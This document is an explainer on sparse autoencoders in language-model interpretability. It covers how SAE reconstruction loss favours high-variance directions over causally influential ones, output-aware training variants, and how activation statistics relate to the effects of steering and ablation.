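# Sparse autoencoder features, activation variance and causal influence: what optimised steering directions add

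## Activations, sparse autoencoders and steering

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. One part may respond to text in Arabic script, another to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Each part has a direction in the model's internal space, and adding that direction while the model generates text often changes the text, which researchers call *steering*. However, SAE training rewards only reconstructing the activity accurately from few parts, regardless of how the activity affects later computation in the model. Some researchers therefore use SAEs to find candidate behaviours, then use gradient descent on the model's output to search for directions that produce them. How much control this search adds is a separate question from whether the model uses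 those directions by itself, and each has its own evidence.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, it holds a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. The list at one layer and one token position is an *activation*, which can be treated as a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, where $d$ ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

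Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most SAE work on them studies a vector called the *residual stream*. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP, a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, both parts take their input from the stream and add their output back into it:

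$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}$$

The activation at any layer is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine each token's probability of coming next.

Because each layer adds its output to the stream, a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 10 works the same way as one that layer 10 produced. Every later layer can use it, and it stays in the stream until some layer cancels it.

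Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect each of the $d$ numbers to mean something on its own. A direction might be meaningful, in the sense that there might be a unit vector $v$ for which $v \cdot x$ is large when some concept is present and small when it isn't. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) built on two hypotheses of this kind. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions. The superposition hypothesis adds that they represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which is possible because a $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones. Superposition would also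 explain why single neurons are so hard to interpret. In the one-layer model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE is a way to look for such directions with nothing but a large collection of activations to go on. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write the common form as an encoder and a decoder:

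$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list $z$ of $n$ numbers, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry $z_i$ says how active *feature* $i$ is (some authors call a feature a *latent*). The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum. If $d_i$ stands for column $i$ of $W_{dec}$, the *decoder direction* of feature $i$, then $\hat{x} = b_{pre} + \sum_i z_i d_i$. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

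$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term sums the feature activations, which penalises the SAE for using many features at once, and $\lambda$ controls how heavily sparsity is weighted against accuracy. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 features were active per token.

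As a side effect, the penalty pulls all activations towards zero, including those that should be large. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a *TopK* SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. Its loss is the reconstruction error alone, without the penalty.

Neither loss contains the language model's output. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this and saw an advantage in it. Because training never uses a feature's effects, those effects can later serve as an independent check on the feature. Gao and colleagues also say that reconstruction is not the real goal. In their extreme example, an infinitely wide SAE with $k=1$ could have a separate feature for every possible activation, and so reconstruct perfectly without explaining anything.

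The usual score for reconstruction is *explained variance*. It is one minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, so an SAE that always output the average would explain 0% of the variance and a perfect SAE would explain 100%. The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%.

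An SAE can explain nearly all the variance in a model's activations and still reconstruct some directions poorly, because the directions that vary most dominate the score. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. A single direction accounts for about 99.9% of that variance, and the SAEs reproduced it almost exactly. They missed 33% of the variance in the other directions, which carry everything else the model represents at that layer. Those directions make up only about 0.11% of the total variance, so the error lowered the score by less than 0.04 percentage points.

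### How a feature gets its label

Training a sparse autoencoder produces features that are numbered but not named. To name one, researchers run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and look for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues showed examples from the top 20 texts for each feature they discussed. For one feature in the largest dictionary, the strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included references to similar bridges and other monuments.

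A feature's top examples can make its label look more accurate than it is, so checking weaker activations as well is useful. Bricken and colleagues did this for a feature they had labelled "Arabic script", which is easy to test because Arabic characters occupy known blocks of Unicode. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% at the feature's weakest activations to 98% at activations above 5. The feature also missed some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fired instead.

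All of this is evidence about when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder. Steering instead uses the decoder direction, which is a different vector. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the encoder as detective and the decoder as generative. They argue that the decoder direction is the more natural candidate for what the feature represents, since a good detector may also have to respond to things other than the signal it detects. Gao and colleagues start training with the two sets of vectors equal, but the vectors can diverge during training. A steering experiment therefore uses the decoder vector to test a label that describes the encoder vector's behaviour.

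### Steering, ablation and patching

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes interventions on activations in a common form. An intervention runs the model on a prompt, replaces the activation $h$ at some layer with an altered version $\Phi(h)$, and lets the remaining layers run as normal. Its *causal effect* is the resulting change in the output. Interventions differ in how they define $\Phi$.

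The simplest choice is to add a direction, $\Phi(x) = x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $v$ is the *steering vector*. Arad and colleagues give an example in which a model from Google's Gemma 2 family continues the opening "She saw a" while being steered with a feature whose decoder direction promotes the word "hair". At low strength, the model wrote about a woman in black clothes, as it would have without steering. At a well-chosen strength, it wrote about a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess, and at high strength it wrote "hair" over and over.

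With SAE features, researchers often *clamp* instead, which means holding the activation of feature $f$ at a chosen value $\alpha$. Jørgensen and Hansen follow a procedure from Templeton and colleagues: compute the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$, rebuild the activation with $z_f$ replaced by $\alpha$, then add $e$ back. Because the decoder is linear, nearly everything cancels and what is left is

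$$x_{new} = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

Clamping a feature is the same as adding its decoder direction, in an amount that depends on how active the feature already was. This holds only if the experimenter adds the error term back. Arad and colleagues pass on the edited reconstruction without it, so their intervention also deletes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

*Ablation* is the case $\alpha = 0$, which gives $x_{new} = x - z_f d_f$. A common variant sets the feature to a reference value, such as its average, instead of zero. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic-script feature on a short Arabic passage, the model's predictions got worse for every token in Arabic script and slightly better for the full stop, which other scripts share. Ablation has no effect on text where the feature is inactive, whereas adding a direction can have an effect on any text, including where the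 model would never have produced that direction.

*Patching* takes the replacement value from another prompt. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". An experimenter records the activation at the end of "Colosseum" in one run and writes it over the activation at the end of "Tower" in the other. If the answer changes to "Rome", then that layer and position carried the information that determined the city. The same trick works for a single direction. With $x'$ as the activation from the other prompt and $v$ of unit length,

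$$x_{new} = x + (v \cdot x' - v \cdot x)\,v$$

changes how much of $v$ is present and leaves the rest alone. The attraction of patching is that the amount of $v$ is one the model really produced on some text, and not one that an experimenter picked.

Steering vectors can also be computed without an SAE. The method that takes the least compute is the *difference of means*, which subtracts the average activation on texts that don't contain a concept from the average activation on texts that do.

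$$v = \bar{x}_{with} - \bar{x}_{without}$$

Making a baseball vector this way requires a set of posts about baseball and a set about other things. The method therefore needs labelled examples, which an SAE doesn't, but it needs no training. Like an SAE, it uses only the model's activations, not its output. An *optimised direction* does depend on the output, because gradient descent adjusts $v$ until a loss measured there is low.

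### What "causal" can mean

The case for optimising steering directions often starts from the claim that SAEs identify "variance-explaining rather than causally important directions", as Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) put it in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They used an SAE to sort the reasoning steps of language models into categories, and for this reason then optimised a steering vector for each category. Their sentence cites nothing in support. That SAEs find variance-explaining directions follows fairly directly from the loss. The loss can't justify the claim that these directions aren't causally important, because a procedure that ignores effects may still find directions that have them. That claim also depends on what "causally important" means, and the term has at least three possible meanings.

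In the weakest sense of "causal", a direction has *influence* if pushing the activation along it changes the output. Every later layer takes its input from the residual stream, so a hard enough push in almost any direction will change the output, even if it only turns the text into nonsense. A demonstration of influence therefore needs a comparison, for instance with random directions of the same length.

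A more demanding reading requires a *labelled effect*, meaning that the output changes in the way the feature's label says. Arad and colleagues show how a feature can have influence without meeting this requirement. One of their features was strongly active on the word "primary". A medium push, again after "She saw a", produced a teacher, and a hard push produced "school" many times with an occasional "primary" in between. The effect was intelligible, but the direction mainly promoted a word that tends to follow "primary" rather than "primary" itself. Bricken and colleagues had made agreement between a feature's triggers and its effects one of their criteria for a useful decomposition. Their Arabic feature met this criterion. When they held it at its highest observed value after a prompt that counted from 1 to 10, the continuation changed in line with its label.

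*Ordinary use* means that the model itself relies on the direction when it processes normal text without intervention. Adding a vector can't establish this, because the addition may create a state that never occurs otherwise. Bricken and colleagues noted that features learned from activations could in theory reflect only structure in the data, with no relevance to how the network functions. Better evidence comes from removing or exchanging the activity that the model itself produces along the direction, as in the ablation on Arabic text.

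Even ablation can mislead. In several of the models that Delisle and Tan examined, the features whose removal did the most damage jointly reconstructed the single dominant direction. Each feature also had a component in other directions, and these components cancelled across the group. Deleting only that component from each top-ranked feature, with the dominant direction left intact, still caused 88–100% of the damage in the four models they tested. This is consistent with ablation doing damage by disrupting the cancellation inside the SAE rather than by removing something the language model needed. Most of these features were also specific to one training run. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most damaging features had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random initialisation.

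A direction that has its labelled effect influences the output. So does a direction the model ordinarily uses, since removing it must change the output somewhere. Neither property implies the other, and influence implies neither. A direction can produce exactly the labelled behaviour but play no part in how the model normally produces it, and a model can rely heavily on a direction whose purpose is mislabelled.

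## Why a reconstruction loss favours variance over effect

Three quantities determine what a feature does to a model's output, and an SAE's loss contains only two of them. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives a first-order formula for the change in output when an experimenter removes feature $i$:

$$\Delta y \approx -\,z_i\,J\,d_i$$

As before, $z_i$ is the feature's activation and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the model's activation. The loss depends on $z_i$ and $d_i$ through the reconstruction, but not on $J$. If the later layers were changed so that a direction no longer affected the output, an SAE trained on the same activations would be the same.

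The same applies to the SAE's errors. For an error $e = x - \hat{x}$, the loss is $\|e\|^2$, which depends on the length of $e$ but not its direction. The output changes by about $Je$, which can depend heavily on direction. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) perturbed GPT-2's activations and measured the change in the model's cross-entropy loss, the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. The effect of a perturbation could vary by up to a factor of a thousand depending on its direction. A perturbation's length correlated only weakly with its effect. The first-order estimate from the gradient generally correlated better, especially in later layers and for small perturbations.

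### A two-coordinate example

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, which vary independently around zero with variances 100 and 1. The output is $y = 5b$. An autoencoder may keep a single direction $u = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, so it reconstructs $x$ as $(u \cdot x)\,u$. Its expected error is the total variance minus the variance along $u$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 = 101 - (100\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta) = 1 + 99\sin^2\theta$$

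The reconstruction loss is smallest at $\theta = 0$, where the autoencoder keeps $a$, discards $b$ and explains 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%. But the output computed from its reconstruction is always zero, and steering along its direction changes only $a$, which does not affect $y$. An autoencoder that kept $b$ instead would reproduce the output perfectly but explain only 1% of the variance. Changing the output to $y = 5000b$ would not change which autoencoder minimises the loss.

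The example also shows how far a good score can understate the error in weaker directions. Delisle and Tan split the fraction of variance unexplained into a part along the dominant direction, which holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, and a part for everything else:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{total} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{1} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{rest}$$

If the SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost exactly, the first term is close to zero and the reported score understates the error elsewhere by a factor of $1/(1-w_1)$. In the two-coordinate case that factor is 101, so a reported 1% of unexplained variance corresponds to about 100% of the variance outside the dominant direction. For the SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B described earlier, the factor is about 890.

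A real direction can come fairly close to $a$. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, took the direction of greatest variance in GPT-2's activations before layer 10. At every position except the first in each text, they replaced the activation's component along this direction with the component from unrelated text. The model's predictions hardly changed. The KL divergence between the original and new predictions, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, was only 0.01, lower than for any other direction among the 30 with the most variance. A standard SAE still reproduced this component faithfully. It had a cluster of 593 features pointing partly away from the direction, while an SAE trained on the model's output had two features in the same region.

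This case is less clear-cut than the invented one, though. The direction is almost the same as that of the huge activations at the first position. The experiment left those activations alone, and the output-trained SAE did reproduce the component there, so the result shows only that the model could do without the component's exact value at other positions.

### What sparsity adds

The two-coordinate autoencoder had to drop $b$ because it could represent only one direction. A sparsity penalty can make an SAE drop $b$ even when its dictionary contains $b$.

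Suppose the activation is a sum of signals along perpendicular unit directions, $x = \sum_i s_i u_i$, that the dictionary contains all of these directions, and that each active feature costs $\lambda$. Because the directions are perpendicular, the loss splits into a separate decision for each signal. Leaving signal $i$ out adds $s_i^2$ to the reconstruction error, while keeping it adds $\lambda$ to the penalty. The loss is therefore lowest if the SAE keeps the signal only when

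$$s_i^2 > \lambda$$

and how strongly the output depends on the signal doesn't come into it.

With $\lambda = 4$ in the earlier example, and both coordinates normally distributed, the SAE keeps $a$ on about 84% of tokens and $b$ on fewer than 5%. If the loss measured squared error in the output instead, the SAE would keep $b$ when $25b^2 > 4$, which holds on about 69% of tokens, and would never keep $a$.

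Practical SAEs apply the threshold in slightly different ways. The penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$ removes signals smaller than $\lambda/2$ and shrinks the rest by $\lambda/2$. A TopK SAE has no fixed threshold, but when the directions are perpendicular it keeps the $k$ largest signals. All of these rules select signals by size alone.

A similar calculation determines which directions get into the dictionary. Under the per-feature penalty, a signal of size $s$ that appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens lowers the average loss by $p(s^2 - \lambda)$ if it gets its own feature. When features are scarce, the dictionary leaves out faint or rare signals. Olmo and colleagues were referring to this when they described standard SAEs as biased towards neglecting features with small activations but a strong influence on the output.

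### Where the argument weakens

How closely an SAE's features follow activation variance depends on the size of its dictionary. They follow it closely in the SAEs of Venhoff and colleagues, which have only 5 to 50 features. These SAEs are trained on activations averaged over each sentence, which have 1,536 entries in one of the smaller models. Venhoff and colleagues say that such a small dictionary is forced to learn whatever best explains the variance, and that this makes the SAE in effect a clustering method. With 15 features, for example, an SAE is unlikely to learn one for a behaviour that changes the activations only slightly, however much that behaviour affects the answer.

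With a second direction, the two-coordinate autoencoder will also learn $b$, because $b$ is all the error that remains once it has accounted for $a$. Similarly, an SAE with millions of features may well contain the weak but influential direction, provided the signal is sometimes large enough to pass the threshold. We would still have to find that direction, because training does not mark it as influential. Ranking features by how well they track a behaviour may not help, because *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that a feature with a stronger observational score need not have a larger effect under intervention.

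Reconstruction quality may also fail to show in advance which whole dictionaries are good. It did not do so in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), which describes SAEs with 8,192 features, trained on an astronomy model, that left only 3.2% of the variance unexplained. Every dictionary went through the same causal test, and the results differed between random seeds by more than the size of the effect being tested.

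The invented example also probably separates variance from effect more than a trained model would. Its variances and effects were chosen freely, but training shapes both in a real model. Writing a signal that no later layer reads does not reduce the training loss, and when later layers do read a signal, a larger one is easier to distinguish from the rest of the residual stream. Variance and effect should therefore correlate, and there is some evidence that they do. Daniel Lee (2024) perturbed GPT-2's activations along random directions that followed the covariance of real activations, which favours directions of high variance. These perturbations changed the model's predictions considerably more than perturbations of the same length in uniformly random directions. So high variance is a reason to expect some effect, but it predicts the size of that effect poorly.

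### Weighting errors by their effect

The obvious remedy is to make an error expensive in proportion to what it does to the output. For small errors, the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the error is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^\top G\,e, \qquad G = J^\top H J$$

where $J$ is now the Jacobian of the logits and $H = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ for predicted probabilities $p$. Replacing $\|e\|^2$ with $e^\top G\,e$ gives a *sensitivity-weighted error*. *FishBack* (2026) uses the matrix $G$ to describe steering at intermediate layers. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) calls the gap between the two ways of measuring error an "objective-metric mismatch", though its experiments don't compute $G$. In the two-coordinate example, with squared error in $y$ in place of the KL divergence, the weight is 25 on errors in $b$ and zero on errors in $a$.

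$G$ is a large matrix that differs from token to token, and the approximation fails when errors are large. Braun and colleagues avoid both problems by running the rest of the model. Their *end-to-end* SAE replaces the activation with its reconstruction and passes that through the remaining layers, whose weights stay fixed. Its loss has no reconstruction term, only the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones, plus the usual sparsity penalty.

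That allows the SAE to produce the right predictions in the wrong way, for instance through a later computation that the model normally uses for something else. Braun and colleagues therefore trained another version with an added loss term, the average squared difference between the activations at all later layers and those of the unmodified model.

They compared the three kinds on GPT-2 small, with 46,080 features each. For the same number of active features, both end-to-end versions raised the model's cross-entropy loss by less than 45% as much as the standard SAE did. Three of the SAEs from layer 6, chosen because they did similar damage, show how many features each kind needed:

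| Trained to match | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. Giving the standard SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much data didn't noticeably narrow the gap. We would expect this from the threshold argument, because many of a standard SAE's active features represent parts of the activation that hardly affect the output.

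However, a loss that measures only output error leaves much of the reconstruction undetermined. With all the weight on $b$, the reconstruction of $a$ doesn't affect the loss. Similarly, in GPT-2, two SAEs trained only on the output from different random seeds learned quite different features, while the standard SAEs and those that also matched later activations were much more consistent across seeds. The output-only SAE at layer 6 also produced reconstructions that averaged 31% of the length of the real activations, excluding the first position. This did little harm to the predictions because the model rescales its activations before each layer uses them.

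A dictionary can therefore reproduce the output well without learning the directions the model uses. Its individual features also do not necessarily have more influence, since end-to-end features did not change the output more than standard ones in Lee's perturbation tests.

### Using the gradient to choose features

Olmo and colleagues left the loss alone and changed which features may be active. Their gradient-aware SAE (*g-SAE*) is a TopK SAE that selects the $k$ features with the largest values of

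$$z_i + \beta\,z_i\,\big|\,d_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}\,\big|$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the language model's cross-entropy loss and $\beta$ sets how much the gradient counts. The product $z_i\,|d_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}|$ is the size of the feature's *attribution*, the first-order estimate of how much removing it would change the model's loss. The SAE then has to minimise ordinary reconstruction error using the features this rule selects. Over training, that pushes the dictionary towards influential directions. In terms of the threshold, a faint signal can now be kept if the output depends on it strongly enough.

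On GPT-2 small, the g-SAE had about the same reconstruction error as a TopK SAE with an equal number of active features, and its reconstructions damaged the model's predictions slightly less. With 32 active features per token, 34% of the g-SAE's features were dead (inactive for five consecutive batches), compared with 43% for the TopK SAE.

The difference in steering was larger. For each feature, Olmo and colleagues found the vocabulary tokens that its decoder direction points towards most, added the direction to the model's activations, and measured how much those tokens' probabilities rose. On average, the g-SAE raised them more than five times as much as the TopK SAE did, and it raised other tokens' probabilities less. The most influential features in the two dictionaries were about equally strong, and most of the gain came from the g-SAE having fewer features with no effect on their tokens.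 This is encouraging because it suggests that the method didn't get its result by producing a few unnaturally powerful directions. But the test covers only single tokens, and Olmo and colleagues leave open whether the advantage carries over to more abstract behaviour.

The method also depends on the gradient reflecting the effect of larger changes. Models can barely respond to small changes around a real activation but respond strongly to larger ones, and a small gradient would then wrongly mark a direction as unimportant.

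### Cheaper corrections since 2024

Later work has mostly tried to get the benefits of output-aware training with less compute. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on reconstruction alone until the last 25 million tokens, then added the KL divergence to the loss. This closed 20–50% of the gap in cross-entropy loss between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat training end-to-end from the start at all but the strictest of four sparsity levels (20 active features).

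At the loosest sparsity level, with 160 active features, training on reconstruction alone did about as well as full end-to-end training. Karvonen guesses that the simpler objective is enough when many features may be active. We would expect this from the threshold argument, because allowing an SAE to use more features lowers the cut-off, so fewer influential signals fall below it.

Karvonen also found that a rank-2 adapter, a very restricted adjustment to the SAE's weights, captured more than half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Much of the damage standard SAEs do to the output therefore seems to come from a simple, easily corrected error rather than from learning the wrong features. The results of Braun and colleagues now seem to be weaker evidence against reconstruction training than they did in 2024.

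Better predictions did not reliably bring better features. On SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, fine-tuning improved some scores and lowered others. SAEs trained end to end from the start did notably worse on several tests, including one that measures whether an intervention can change one fact about a city, such as its location, without changing others. Karvonen says these SAEs might still be more faithful to the model's computation, if that computation is messier than the features that score well on these tests.

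Other methods take later layers into account without running the whole model at each training step. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains features to predict the next layer's sparse code. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) estimated one Jacobian for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over many texts, and kept the 1,536 of 2,304 directions that it transmits most strongly to the final layer. They then trained SAEs only on those directions, so the loss did not include errors in the others. Discarding the other directions made it easier to read concepts off the raw activations using a few numbers, but most of that advantage disappeared once they trained SAEs.

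The discarded directions also affected the model's performance. Removing them, with no SAE involved, eliminated 5–8% of its advantage over a version with that layer's activations set to zero. Noroozi and colleagues note that a direction with little effect on average may matter in particular contexts. For example, its average effect would be zero if it raised an output in half of all contexts and lowered it by the same amount in the other half.

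Changes to SAE training can remove some of the bias towards variance without using any information about the output. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) scores features by the angle between activation and feature, which reduces the extra weight that long activations get during training. Ablating features chosen for a concept then had fewer side effects than with a standard SAE. Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. At the same sparsity, the resulting SAEs did up to 44% less damage to the model's predictions. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but only by 0.8–4.9% in the other models they tested. In the two-coordinate example, subtracting $a$ would make the autoencoder choose $b$, but only because $b$ is the next-largest direction. If there were a third coordinate with variance 10 and no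 effect on the output, the autoencoder would choose that one instead.

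## What activation statistics can and cannot reveal about interventions

Researchers usually choose features for steering or ablation by comparing their activations. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), for example, averages each feature's activation over texts that show a behaviour and over neutral texts, selects the features with the largest differences, and combines their decoder directions into a steering vector. Other methods listed in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compare how often a feature is active, or combine frequency with strength. These scores measure association, since computing them doesn't involve changing an activation and observing the effect.

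The problem is older than SAEs. A *probe* is a simple model, often a linear regression, that predicts some property from activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a 2021 study of "amnesic probing", in which researchers removed the information that a probe had found and measured the change in the model's behaviour. A probe's accuracy did not reliably predict how much the behaviour changed.

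In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Yifeng Guo, Yanran Li and Xiang Chen work out how activation statistics relate to the effects of interventions on SAE features. In their opening example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI, a statistical method that scores features' importance while accounting for correlations between them, selected 39 features for this kind of question. Ablating the top-ranked feature moved the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd moved it to 0.403, although it changed the activations only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the fact, under a rule that required gradient-based selection to have done better, so it illustrates a possible failure but doesn't show how often such failures occur.

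### Attribution

Let $x$ be the activation, here including every token position after the first, and let $F(x)$ be the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer. An intervention replaces $x$ with $x + \Delta(x)$, where $\Delta(x)$ is the *edit*. Its attribution is the average, over prompts, of the edit times the gradient:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x)\cdot\nabla F(x)\big]$$

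Attribution estimates the effect the intervention would have if the output kept changing at the rate it has at the unedited activation. After one backward pass per prompt, attributing any number of features takes almost no further compute. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, typically work with an SAE of 2 million features, and testing these directly would take a separate run of the model for each one.

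A feature's attribution depends on the intervention. For steering with a fixed edit $\varepsilon d_i$, it is $\varepsilon\, d_i \cdot \gamma$, where $\gamma = \mathbb{E}[\nabla F(x)]$ is the mean gradient. For ablation, it is $-\mathbb{E}[z_i\, d_i\cdot\nabla F(x)]$. A feature that never fires on these prompts therefore has zero attribution for ablation but can have a large attribution for steering.

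Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe this as the difference between features that could cause a given completion and features that did cause it. They want the latter, so they use the attribution of replacing a direction's activity with its average value:

$$\delta_i = -(g\cdot d_i)\,\big((x-\bar{x})\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the completion. The score is large when the direction both makes the completion more likely and is more active than usual.

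Activation provides information that the gradient lacks. In experiments on vision models, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compared features chosen by gradient alone with features chosen by gradient times activation. When 128 features were chosen by gradient alone, 96% of them were inactive throughout the part of the image under study. Steering with features chosen this way had larger effects at low strength, but the effects levelled off sooner and were less specific to the target.

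### Data can leave the slope undetermined

Suppose we observe two prompts, with activations $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ and outputs 0 and 1. The function $F(x) = x_1 + t\,x_2$ fits these observations for any number $t$. Adding 1 to the second coordinate changes the output by $t$, but we can't determine $t$ from the data because the second coordinate never varied.

Guo and colleagues prove the general version. Let $V$ be the space spanned by the differences between observed activations, and take any vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to it. With $x_1$ now standing for one of the observed activations, define

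$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta\cdot(x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero at every observed activation, so $F$ and $F_\zeta$ give the same output on all the data. Every statistic computed from the data is also the same, including correlations, rank tests, differences of means and probe coefficients. However, the term adds $\zeta$ to the gradient, which shifts the attribution by $\bar{u}\cdot\zeta$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average edit. Unless $\bar{u}$ lies in $V$, we can choose $\zeta$ to give the attribution any value. Assuming that $F$ is smooth doesn't rule this out, because the added term is linear and adds no curvature.

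How much this matters depends on the amount of data. Guo and colleagues compare prompts only with others that have the same task, answer and length. These groups contain at most eleven prompts, so $V$ has at most ten dimensions, while the activation at a single position has between 768 and 4,096. The median share of a steering edit's length that fell outside $V$ was at least 99.94% in every model, but such a high share was almost inevitable with so few prompts. A large and varied collection of activations might span the whole space, and the theorem would then no longer apply. Even then, we wouldn't have measured the output for activations between or beyond those observed, and steering often goes beyond them.

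The theorem also concerns what we can infer from activation data alone. Anyone with the model's weights can compute the gradient and determine how an intervention affects the output for the prompts at hand.

### Why a regression slope and an attribution differ

A ranking of features makes no prediction about how far the output will move, so Guo and colleagues need a way to turn association into a prediction. They regress the output on a feature's *score* $a\cdot x$, which is the activation's component along the feature's decoder direction at the final position of the prompt. If the slope is $\beta$, the regression implies that an intervention will change the output by

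$$\rho = \beta\,(a\cdot\bar{u})$$

This applies to correlations and differences in mean activation between two classes as well as to probes, because for a given feature and target, both are rescaled versions of the same slope.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are always equal, $x = (X, X)$, and that the output depends only on the second, $F(x) = x_2$. A regression of the output on the first coordinate has slope 1 and fits perfectly. But if we steer by adding 1 to the first coordinate, the output does not change, and the attribution to that coordinate is correctly zero. Something like this can happen in an SAE whenever a concept is spread over several features that tend to fire together.

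In general, the gap between the two estimates splits exactly into three parts. Write $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the activations, $y$ for the output, and

$$v = \frac{a\cdot\bar{u}}{a^\top\Sigma a}\,\Sigma a$$

for the change in the whole activation that would normally accompany a change in the score as large as the one the edit makes. Then

$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{\frac{a\cdot\bar{u}}{a^\top\Sigma a}\,a^\top\big(\mathrm{cov}(x,y)-\Sigma\gamma\big)}_{\text{Stein residual}} + \underbrace{(v-\bar{u})\cdot\gamma}_{\text{omitted variable}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta(x)-\bar{u})\cdot(\nabla F(x)-\gamma)\big]}_{\text{edit-gradient covariance}}$$

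The *Stein residual* arises when the output is curved. Regression fits a line through different prompts, while the gradient is the slope at each prompt, and on a curve the two slopes can differ.

The *omitted-variable term* accounts for the two identical coordinates. In the data, the second coordinate always moves with the first, so $v = (1, 1)$, but the edit moves only the first, so $\bar{u} = (1, 0)$. The two vectors differ in the second coordinate, which is the one that matters. The same term appears when an intervention changes token positions that the regression doesn't include.

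The *edit-gradient covariance* is nonzero when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it vary together across prompts. It is zero for steering with a fixed vector, since the edit is the same on every prompt. It can be large for ablation, since ablating a rarely active feature changes the activations on only a few prompts, and the model may be unusually sensitive to the edit on those prompts.

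Guo and colleagues give one small example of each. The last column below adds the average change that the edit really makes.

| Activation | Output | Edit | Regression's prediction | Attribution | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $(X, X)$ | $x_2$ | add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
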